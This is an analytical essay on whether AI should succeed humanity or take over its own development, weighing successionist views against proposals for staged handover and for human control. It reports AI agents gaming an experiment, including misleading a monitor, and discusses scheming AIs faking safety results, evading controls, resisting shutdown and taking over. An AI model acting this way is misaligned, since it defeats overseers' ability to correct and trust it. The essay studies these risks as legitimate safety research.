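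Sutton has also argued that controlling AI can be wrong. According to Rifat, Sutton compared treating powerful AI systems as mere tools to slavery and suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He said that people with different goals mostly live together in peace, so AIs might not need to share all of our goals. But people do this under laws that bind everyone, and they are roughly equal in strength, since even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep. If the fourth step is true, that equality won't last. And even if some AIs deserve freedom, a citizen's freedom doesn't normally include the right to govern everyone else.

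### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, is more selective about what should inherit the future. In *Richard Sutton*, the page for his podcast episode with Sutton, he asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us.

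Faggella presented his reasons in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Vox attended. He described consciousness (the capacity for experience and moral value) as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He called humanity its current torch and said an AI might be a better one, carrying the flame much further and creating kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine.

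This implies at least two criteria. The successor must be conscious, since otherwise the flame goes out, and it must be able to extend experience and value well beyond what people could achieve. Skill at engineering satisfies neither criterion. An unconscious system could outperform every human researcher at AI development and still be, on Faggella's view, a disastrous heir. The title of another Faggella episode, *Martin Rees*, suggests that the cosmologist holds a similarly conditional view, that we should step aside "If They're Conscious". Judging what a successor would be worth involves asking how anyone could establish that an AI was conscious, and whether its experiences would make up for the loss of humanity.

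Someone also has to make sure that the successor meets the criteria. Vox reports that successionists think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. But an AI that isn't aligned with human values could as easily be morally worse than people as better. To get a worthy successor without relying on luck, developers would have to aim for certain qualities and use human judgement to decide which ones matter. In Wright (2026), a recorded conversation, the journalist Robert Wright and Faggella discuss succession scenarios to avoid, so Faggella doesn't regard every takeover as a success.

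Effective accelerationists seem less particular about what kind of AI succeeds humanity. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement in 2022, describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. According to Vox, he thinks the best thing people can do is develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Faggella's criteria, by contrast, give a reason to go slowly, because a rushed successor might be unworthy and there might be no second attempt.

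### Who holds these views

The guests in New York disagreed about what they wanted. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how best to merge with people, who should then "take it off the leash" and let it control its own evolution. This is close to putting AI in charge of both AI and human development. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

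Vox calls the view "highly influential" and reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attendance is weak evidence of belief. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Vox also mentions that Sam Altman once posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to Verdon. That sounds more like a boast about speed than a wish to see humanity replaced, and Altman has since said that people should deeply control the future.

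The most famous successionist remark comes second-hand from Elon Musk, who says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk testified in court in April 2026 that Page had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and had made the accusation when Musk worried about the risks. Musk had a stake in the story, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission and told the jury that the company existed because of Page's insult.

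Earlier accounts disagree about the date. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times report in placing the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, while Fortune (2023) follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in placing a similar argument at a birthday party in 2013. Vox says Page thought "we should let digital minds take over", which goes further than Musk's reported testimony. Someone could call Musk a speciesist for ignoring the interests of digital minds and still not want them to rule. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence of what Page believes, and it gives no reason to think the belief is true.

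### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for succession. It concerns well-being and hardly depends on AI being better at intellectual tasks. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
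2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay.
3. Such creatures could live much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
4. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains humans could have sustained better lives.
5. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
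6. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort, at a comparatively low cost to people already alive.
7. So, once such creatures are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

Shiller imagines that people would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation would be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether this is an obligation or just "the good and decent thing" to do. He doesn't want anyone killed or forced to comply, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children.

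Shiller's fifth premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is the main moral one. He defends it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves slightly by doing far greater harm to future generations. His example is climate change. Heavy use of fossil fuels alters who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed without it. They can't complain that they would have been better off if we had burned less. If the pollution is still wrong, he argues, it must be because we chose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. And if that difference in well-being is a reason against choosing the worse future, it should also be a reason for choosing the better one.

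He adds that almost every policy that affects the far future does some good and some harm. If only the harms counted, nearly all such policies would be forbidden. So benefits must have some weight, but they could have less than harms. A person could then approve of a railway that does the future much more good than harm, and still see no duty to bring about the best future available.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life valuable, because achievement requires the risk of failure. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal set by chance. Nobody thinks our susceptibility to cancer is lucky, for example. The second objection is that technology could perfect people instead. He answers that building good lives from scratch is probably easier than repairing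 bodies that evolution didn't make easy to fix, and that people would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be more varied, and that if the human species itself has value, a few small human communities would preserve it.

The sixth premise is easier to doubt. Many people care a great deal about having human descendants and the survival of their language, religion or nation. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. *Why I am not a successionist* replies that a person can prefer their own kind as they prefer their own family, without claiming that only biological humans have value. It is hard to say which comparison is better, but Shiller's principle may not depend on the answer. The principle concerns how much living people would lose through replacement,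 and losing something they care about harms them even if they are wrong to care about it. Danaher's argument could help Shiller, since people who thought of artificial offspring as continuing their lives' work would lose less.

Another difficulty is that the argument also applies to our successors. If better and more efficient creatures should replace us, still better ones should later replace them, and so on for as long as designs improve. Shiller might accept this, but he hopes for a perpetual utopia, and its inhabitants would have to keep being replaced.

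He acknowledges that a reader could take the argument as a reductio, showing that at least one of its assumptions must be false. He thinks sceptics can most reasonably deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. They might also find some human value that nothing artificial could replace, or take what he considers the extreme view that we owe future generations very little.

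Shiller's first two premises also assume that people control what they make. He begins by saying there is "something selfish" about the fear that humans might be unable to predict or control creatures smarter than themselves. But creatures that their makers can't control might not have good lives. If people handed over AI development before they knew how to build happy and decent minds, the AIs might design successors that were merely efficient, or that suffered. A reader who accepted all of Shiller's premises would therefore have a strong reason to keep people in charge of AI development until they could choose what kind of successor to create.

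## The case for handing over in stages, with humans keeping the last word

People who want to stay in charge until they know how to build a safe successor still have to learn how, and they may have to do it before someone else builds an unsafe one. Many safety researchers expect AI to do most of this work. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Josh Clymer (2025) writes that automating safety research is the main plan of many AI companies. Clymer is a safety researcher and hopes to make his own job unnecessary. He thinks people only need to build trustworthy AI systems that are somewhat better than they are at safety research, and that those systems can then work out how to align a superintelligence.

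His main reason is that people can test a system of roughly human ability much more easily than a superintelligence. Such a system could also do research quickly. If it worked ten times as fast as people, it would do about five years of human work in six months.

### When a handover is safer than oversight

Clymer doesn't ask whether a handover would be safe in absolute terms. He asks whether it would be safer than continued human oversight. Human overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misaligned system or simply make mistakes, so keeping them isn't automatically the cautious choice. To make the comparison easier, he imagines a company that replaces its staff with AI agents one for one and changes nothing else. He argues that this makes development safer if two conditions hold:

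- **The capability condition.** The AI is better than the people it replaces at everything the delegated task involves.
- **The trust condition.** The AI is at least as trustworthy as those people for as long as the task lasts.

The capability condition requires the AI to be good at engineering, anticipating threats, predicting how its actions will affect the world and recognizing when it might be wrong. Clymer expects developers to be able to check all this fairly easily. They could question the AI as they would a job candidate and watch it work for several months. They could also remove a year of safety research from its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results.

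The trust condition is harder to check because a scheming AI would pass the same tests as an honest one. Clymer calls an AI trustworthy if it is about as safe as it appears to be. He doesn't require perfection, since human researchers also mix honest effort with a desire for approval. But an AI workforce that does ten times as much work has ten times as many chances to do harm, so even if each agent is as trustworthy as a person, the workforce could still be more dangerous.

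Clymer doesn't expect the handover to happen at a single moment. He imagines a researcher who must approve every deployment while AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. The researcher formally has the last word, but wouldn't notice if the agents faked their safety results. Clymer considers the handover in this scenario to have already happened.

### One handover, a chain of handovers, or an adviser

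People could delegate three tasks to an AI. They could ask it to do everything needed to create a safe superintelligence. They could ask it only to build a somewhat more capable successor, which would then build another, and so on. Or they could ask it for advice on whether to trust it with either of those tasks.

A single handover requires the most trust at the start, because the AI's work will soon go far beyond anything people have tested it on. A chain of handovers reaches the same point in smaller steps. An untrustworthy adviser could recommend itself, although using an adviser seems the most cautious option. An honest one might still overlook something important, so Clymer wants people to understand for themselves what the delegated task would involve. He suggests combining the strategies.

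Clymer also suggests extra protection in case the AIs are less aligned than they seem. AIs could police one another, or earn rewards for reporting misconduct. Before any handover, closely supervised AIs could study whether it was wise, continuing until further human research was unlikely to change the answer. He would rather rely on alignment, and he expects AIs to escape these controls eventually.

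### Whether alignment survives the chain

Clymer's argument that alignment will persist resembles a proof by induction:

1. At the start, the AI agents maintain their alignment at least as well as human overseers would.
2. If they do so at one stage, they will do so at the next, because behaving safely includes keeping themselves and their successors safe.
3. So they will do so until the task is finished.

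The conclusion is comparative. If human overseers would also have lost control, AIs that do equally well will lose it too.

The argument also requires that the agents don't all go wrong together. If they are copies, a single persuasive piece of philosophy could spread through all of them and change their values, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and objected. Clymer therefore requires the agents' failures to be no more closely linked to one another than to human failures. This is hard to meet for systems that share a design and most of their training.

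The second premise is vulnerable to small errors. Suppose each generation of AI has a 0.98 probability of passing on its alignment, provided it was aligned itself. The probability that alignment survives twenty generations is then

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A company could be 98% confident at each step that the next generation of AI is aligned and still have about a one in three chance of ending up with a misaligned AI after twenty generations. After fifty, the chance of success would be about 36%.

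Clymer replies that errors need not accumulate. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push and goes over the edge only after a hard one. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from Redwood Research, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt develops a similar idea, which he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". AIs are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so.

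If the basin exists, the probability that each generation passes on its alignment rises from 0.98. If the chance of failure starts at 2% and halves with every generation, the probability that alignment survives twenty generations is about 0.96, and adding more generations hardly lowers it. But if the chance of failure grows by a tenth each generation, because more capable systems are harder to check, the probability that alignment survives all twenty falls to about 0.30. Nobody knows which pattern real systems would follow.

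Greenblatt is "pretty confident that something like this is real", but he says it is unclear how the basin works or how easily developers could get an AI into it. The AIs would have to want to correct their own flaws, be able to recognise them even in work that people can't check, and have enough time to fix them before building something more capable. A scheming AI would start outside the basin, and it could use the same skills to preserve its own goals in its successors. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, so he uses the basin to explain how alignment might improve once people have achieved enough of it.

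### Why not wait for a much better AI?

Greenblatt recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, rather than waiting for much more capable ones. He expects less capable AIs to be less likely to scheme and easier to supervise. They would also do less damage if someone stole them, and people would have a better chance of recovering if trusting them proved to be a mistake, though he doesn't put much hope in recovering.

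He also doesn't think a company would gain much speed by waiting. AIs that are only as capable as the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast. People will probably need at least a few months to prepare for a safe handover, so it matters little whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times as fast as people. The AIs could also decide for themselves whether to hand over to a more capable system, after studying the question for longer than people could.

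He worries that companies will postpone the handover because it sounds frightening, but keep building more powerful systems. He would welcome a delay in both, but delaying only the handover would leave people supervising systems that are increasingly hard to supervise.

There may be no suitable AI of modest ability, however. Some of the work requires making good judgements from very little data. If this takes an AI that learns as efficiently as the best human experts, it could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime and soon become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

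After a handover, the AIs would have to keep alignment research from falling behind advances in capability. Greenblatt calls this extra work a tax, which is 100% if keeping an AI safe takes as much research as making it more capable. The tax could be close to zero, or safety could take ten times as much research as capability. In a race, the time this takes comes out of a company's lead over its rivals. Greenblatt thinks that if the AIs got a good start, a lead of about a month would give them a high chance of managing the risks, which he writes as ">90%?", with the question mark.

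We can infer little from this estimate about how likely a good start is. The estimate also allows for the AIs gaining more time, for example by lobbying for new policies, or by making agreements with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. People might reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to sabotage a foreign power.

### Research that can be tested and research that cannot

A company doesn't have to hand over all its safety research at once. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved, such as a new model's score on a coding test. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they have to judge the work mostly by thinking about it.

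Much alignment research is normal science, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest. But experiments on today's models can't establish whether the same method would work on a superintelligence, and deciding how much to infer from them is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism than in normal science. He would therefore automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

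Carlsmith also distinguishes automation from handover. He uses the term "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People could still supervise such an AI, reading its work as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. In principle, this could help even if the AI were far better at research than they were, so Carlsmith rejects the idea that oversight becomes pointless once AI outperforms people.

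### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Experiments at Anthropic provide some evidence that AI can already do the testable kind of research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) described agents that studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader experiment on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

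For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

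The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for instance, closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even a single test.

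Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

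Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference. But people had chosen which failures to work on and which tests to use, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could have decided what was worth fixing.

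In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues tried one step in a chain of handovers by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised Opus's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the difference in ability between the two models was small. The 65% is also a score on Petri, an automated tool for provoking misbehaviour. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so it may exaggerate how well the model would behave elsewhere. In the main experiment, the researchers had kept Petri as a final test that no agent was trying to pass.

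The researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and agents can't use this approach on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. The version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these attempts, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they used training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the agents often revealed their plans in their written reasoning and weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the detection method might miss more careful cheating.

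Giving the work to a team of AIs could cause other problems. In a separate Anthropic study of AI organisations, teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Garbage in, garbage out

The best-known objection to the plan concerns conceptual research. Clymer attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to solve it. If they train the AI by rewarding answers they approve of, it will learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but that may not help enough, since experts often can't tell which side of a debate about AI is right.

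Yudkowsky gave the example of a foundation that wrongly expects human-level AI to arrive in 2050. If its staff grade the AI's answers and reward essays that reassure them, how could they train an AI to tell them that their forecast is groundless?

Clymer replies that developers should reward good ways of forming beliefs instead of particular conclusions. Graders would judge whether the AI responds sensibly to evidence and notices important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then check the AI's forecasts, or see whether it rediscovers findings missing from its training data. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone without having to place it on the target.

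This is a good answer for questions that are eventually settled, because an accurate forecast can prove the graders wrong. It is less convincing for conceptual questions, such as whether a safety argument applies to a new kind of mind. As with Carl Shulman's plan for moral questions, nobody would have a result to check the answer against. Clymer also accepts that his method fails if the AI is badly misaligned. An AI that mainly wanted approval could appear to seek the truth but stop when people didn't want to hear it.

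In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. They consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps assess whether the next is safe. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

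Correct research can also lead to a false conclusion if its uncertainties are linked. Suppose ten papers each give a reason to think a new AI is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the AI is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, as papers by similarly trained AIs may, the risk could be as high as 10%.

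This is another reason the figure of 0.98 in the earlier example may be too optimistic. A company would have to estimate that probability from the same research, so the same flaw could make it confident and wrong at every step. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when a prediction fails, but in alignment research that failure might be the release of a dangerous AI. Anthropic's experiment largely avoided this problem because people had chosen the tests in advance, but they can't do that for every question a handover would raise.

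### What people would keep, and the danger of haste

Greenblatt wants people to keep the long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would deal with immediate dangers, consult people where appropriate and return any power they acquired. They would also let people modify them or shut them down through an official process. This handover is more limited than the one Bentham's Bulldog wants, because it doesn't give AIs authority to settle moral questions for everyone.

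But people would keep the last word only as long as the AIs respected it. Greenblatt uses "full deference" to mean a situation in which people have no independent means of control and would be in trouble if the AIs proved badly misaligned. The AIs would then be in charge of AI development in practice, even if they were willing to take orders. Their safety work would also raise moral questions, such as how far they may go in persuading a government to act. Before that stage, people could hand over some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, but Greenblatt expects human work to become too slow to compete.

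Greenblatt warns that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and says it would be far better to gain more time. If AIs worked 50 times as fast as people, a trial lasting a few weeks could include a project that would take people several years. But if the project were conceptual, people might also need years to judge the result. Greenblatt thinks a few years of slower progress would make testing much easier, and that trying to do it all in a few months would probably be "a huge mess".

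Even so, he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option if nobody can gain more time. He requires the AIs to be a better bet than the alternatives, and acknowledges that this standard could eventually permit an extremely risky handover. Clymer's two conditions have a similar weakness, because they compare AI with whatever human oversight remains. A company could race ahead until its staff no longer understood its systems, and then correctly argue that handing over was the safer choice.

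## The case for keeping humans in charge

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI development think no company should let its systems become more capable than its staff, but their reasons conflict. Some think nobody could control a superintelligence, so nobody should build one for now. Some think developers could design a very capable AI that leaves authority with people. Others deny that greater intelligence would give AI control, and expect people to keep directing it as they direct other machines. The disagreement matters because a ban on superintelligence would be a serious mistake if AI will stay as manageable as other machines, while ordinary safety engineering would protect no one if a superintelligence would escape any control.

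### Refusing to build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the best-known case against building a superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, at least for any superintelligence that developers make with methods like today's. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow an AI by training it. They don't write its goals, and they can't yet read them.
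2. Training rewards behaviour, so an AI can acquire drives that produce the right behaviour in training and something else later. Evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, for example, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have other uses for the land, energy and matter that people need.
4. It would win any conflict, and people would get no second attempt.

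The second step is a good reason to expect unintended goals, but a superintelligence might still keep some concern for people, just as people who use sweeteners still eat food. Even a little concern could be enough for it to leave them one planet. Yudkowsky and Soares think this very unlikely. Greenblatt, by contrast, hopes that AIs will correct small errors in their own alignment. Nobody can test either view on a superintelligence without building one.

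The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doesn't expect better methods to make superintelligent AI controllable. In a podcast interview quoted by the blogger shanzson in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he says he spent at least five years trying to make AI safe, found that every problem contained ten more, and concluded that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible. He thinks switching it off would fail too, because nobody can switch off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, and a superintelligence could also copy itself and act first.

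Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on the word "indefinite". If people had a 0.1% chance of losing control each year, they would have about a 63% chance of losing it within a thousand years. But the same calculation applies to human control of nuclear weapons, so the impossibility of perfect, perpetual safety isn't unique to AI. Yampolskiy must also claim that the danger would be large and would come soon. He challenges anyone who disagrees to prove that control is possible, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible.

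One of shanzson's readers objected instead that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't necessarily want to. The reader expected a superintelligence to identify with its creators and protect them. shanzson replied that it might see people as the only ones who could shut it down, or kill them as a side effect of its research. Neither prediction has much evidence behind it, but the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to run the experiment, especially when everyone else is part of it. Yampolskiy adds that people can't consent to an experiment that nobody can explain to them.

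Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy all accept the original argument's claim that human oversight will fail once AI far outperforms the overseers. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* compares the overseer to the chief executive of a growing company who lives through only about a week for each year of the company's business. The opponents of superintelligence conclude that nobody should found such a company, rather than that the executive should step aside. Similarly, if inspectors had no way to inspect a new kind of bridge, it would be better to stop building those bridges than to give up on inspection. The original argument leaves out this option because it assumes that the superior AI will arrive and asks only who should be in charge afterwards.

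In October 2025 the option became a public demand. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stay in force until developers met two conditions:

1. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The project must also have "strong public buy-in".

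Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a supporter, so support isn't limited to one political camp. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, the organisers' own polling found that 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo. However, it is easy to agree that something dangerous should wait until it is safe, and these figures don't measure what people would give up for the delay.

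Because the Statement's first condition includes the word "controllably", a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that answered to nobody would fail it. The Statement therefore rules out Bentham's Bulldog's virtuous rulers as well as misaligned ones. The second condition concerns who may make the decision, so it would apply even if scientists had settled every question about safety, and no improvement in an AI's ability could satisfy it.

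The first condition may be impossible to meet. If Yampolskiy is right, an honest consensus would never form, and the prohibition would be permanent. Even if he is wrong, scientists would have to agree about a system nobody had built, using experiments on weaker ones, and Carlsmith doubts how much can be learned from such experiments.

Some critics reject the scenario of runaway AI altogether. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes it as a persistent trope of science fiction, but also calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. A danger can be familiar from films and still be real. Enforcement is a more serious weakness in the case for human control, and opponents of superintelligence disagree about it. Yampolskiy doubts that laws would be sufficient, since a court could hardly punish someone after humanity had been destroyed.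 He hopes to persuade developers that they would die too, but that will restrain only those who believe him.

### Designing AI to defer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give machines fixed goals. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those are. When someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine learns that it was about to do something unwanted.

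In his worked example, a robot called Robbie is considering an expensive hotel booking for a woman called Harriet. It can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let Harriet switch it off if she objects. Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and +60. Booking at once is therefore worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Robbie lets Harriet decide, there is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, which is then worth +30 on average, and a 40% chance that she switches Robbie off:

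$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18.$$

So Robbie does best by leaving the switch in Harriet's hands. More generally, if $u$ is the value of the action to her and she always chooses correctly,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0).$$

The expected value of letting Harriet, the human, decide is at least as high as the best that Robbie, the machine, can do alone. The two are equal only when Robbie is already sure whether the action is good or bad. Robbie could therefore be far more intelligent than Harriet and still gain from her veto, because she has information about her own preferences that it lacks.

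The main objection is that the machine's deference may not last. In the example, if Harriet sometimes presses the wrong button, Robbie should still let her decide as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. But if Robbie then studies her for years and becomes confident that a certain booking is worth between −2 and +18 to her, it has so little left to learn from her that an error rate of just over 1% makes it better to go ahead without asking. The machine gains less from listening to people as it learns more about them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

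If Robbie's confidence is justified, ignoring Harriet is good for her, and she is like an amateur vetoing Magnus Carlsen's moves. If Robbie has misunderstood her, perhaps because its picture of human preferences leaves something out, it will ignore the switch when she most needs it. Russell can answer that a well-designed machine should stay uncertain, since billions of people want different things and keep changing their minds. Designers would then have to build in uncertainty that a superintelligence could never resolve through further study. They would also need a way to give a modern AI this aim, and training that rewards behaviour could produce a system that only acts uncertain.

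Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would avoid the problem by building AI that has no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and colleagues, calls this proposal "Scientist AI". Its world model produces theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Since several theories may fit the evidence, the system reports how uncertain it is. It treats what people write as something to explain rather than imitate, so it could learn that people lie to get what they want without learning to lie itself.

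Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. A public election forecast, for example, might change the result, and a system that scored well by making its forecasts come true would have acquired something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train their system on an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. They would also ask it questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training problem has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to that solution. They say present systems, by contrast, tend to become more deceptive with more training.

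Scientist AI has three proposed uses. It could help human scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. It could also help people build a superintelligence more safely.

Scientist AI would still leave people with a real decision about how much risk to accept, because no prediction can settle that. If agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day, as in Clymer's example, and the guardrail allowed each task a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the company could expect up to three or four disasters a year.

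A company could easily turn a system that predicts into one that acts. It could ask the system which action would most probably double the company's profits, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, against earlier proposals for systems that only give advice, that agents will outcompete them because agents are more useful and can choose what to learn from. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a guardrail partly because they expect some people to build agents anyway. They mention people who would deliberately release a self-preserving AI to replace humanity. Scientist AI can't restrain anyone who doesn't use it. It is also still a research plan, and developers would have to show that a system without goals can keep up with systems that have them.

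### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both camps misunderstand what makes anyone powerful. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans can now alter the planet's climate because they have gained knowledge and tools, while their brains have stayed much the same. AI is another tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

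On this view, a capable AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it first gains power and then uses it against people. Safety researchers who expect superintelligence mostly give up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step instead. They expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, but would use existing engineering methods to keep AI systems from acquiring dangerous power. These include limiting a system's access to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, auditing it, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and making important actions reversible.

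"AI as Normal Technology" proposes that people specify what AI should do and supervise how it does it. It argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because either the person would end up approving everything without real scrutiny or the system would lose to a less safe competitor. It expects specifying and supervising to make up a growing share of human work, and compares the change to industrialisation, which moved factory workers from manual labour to operating and monitoring machines.

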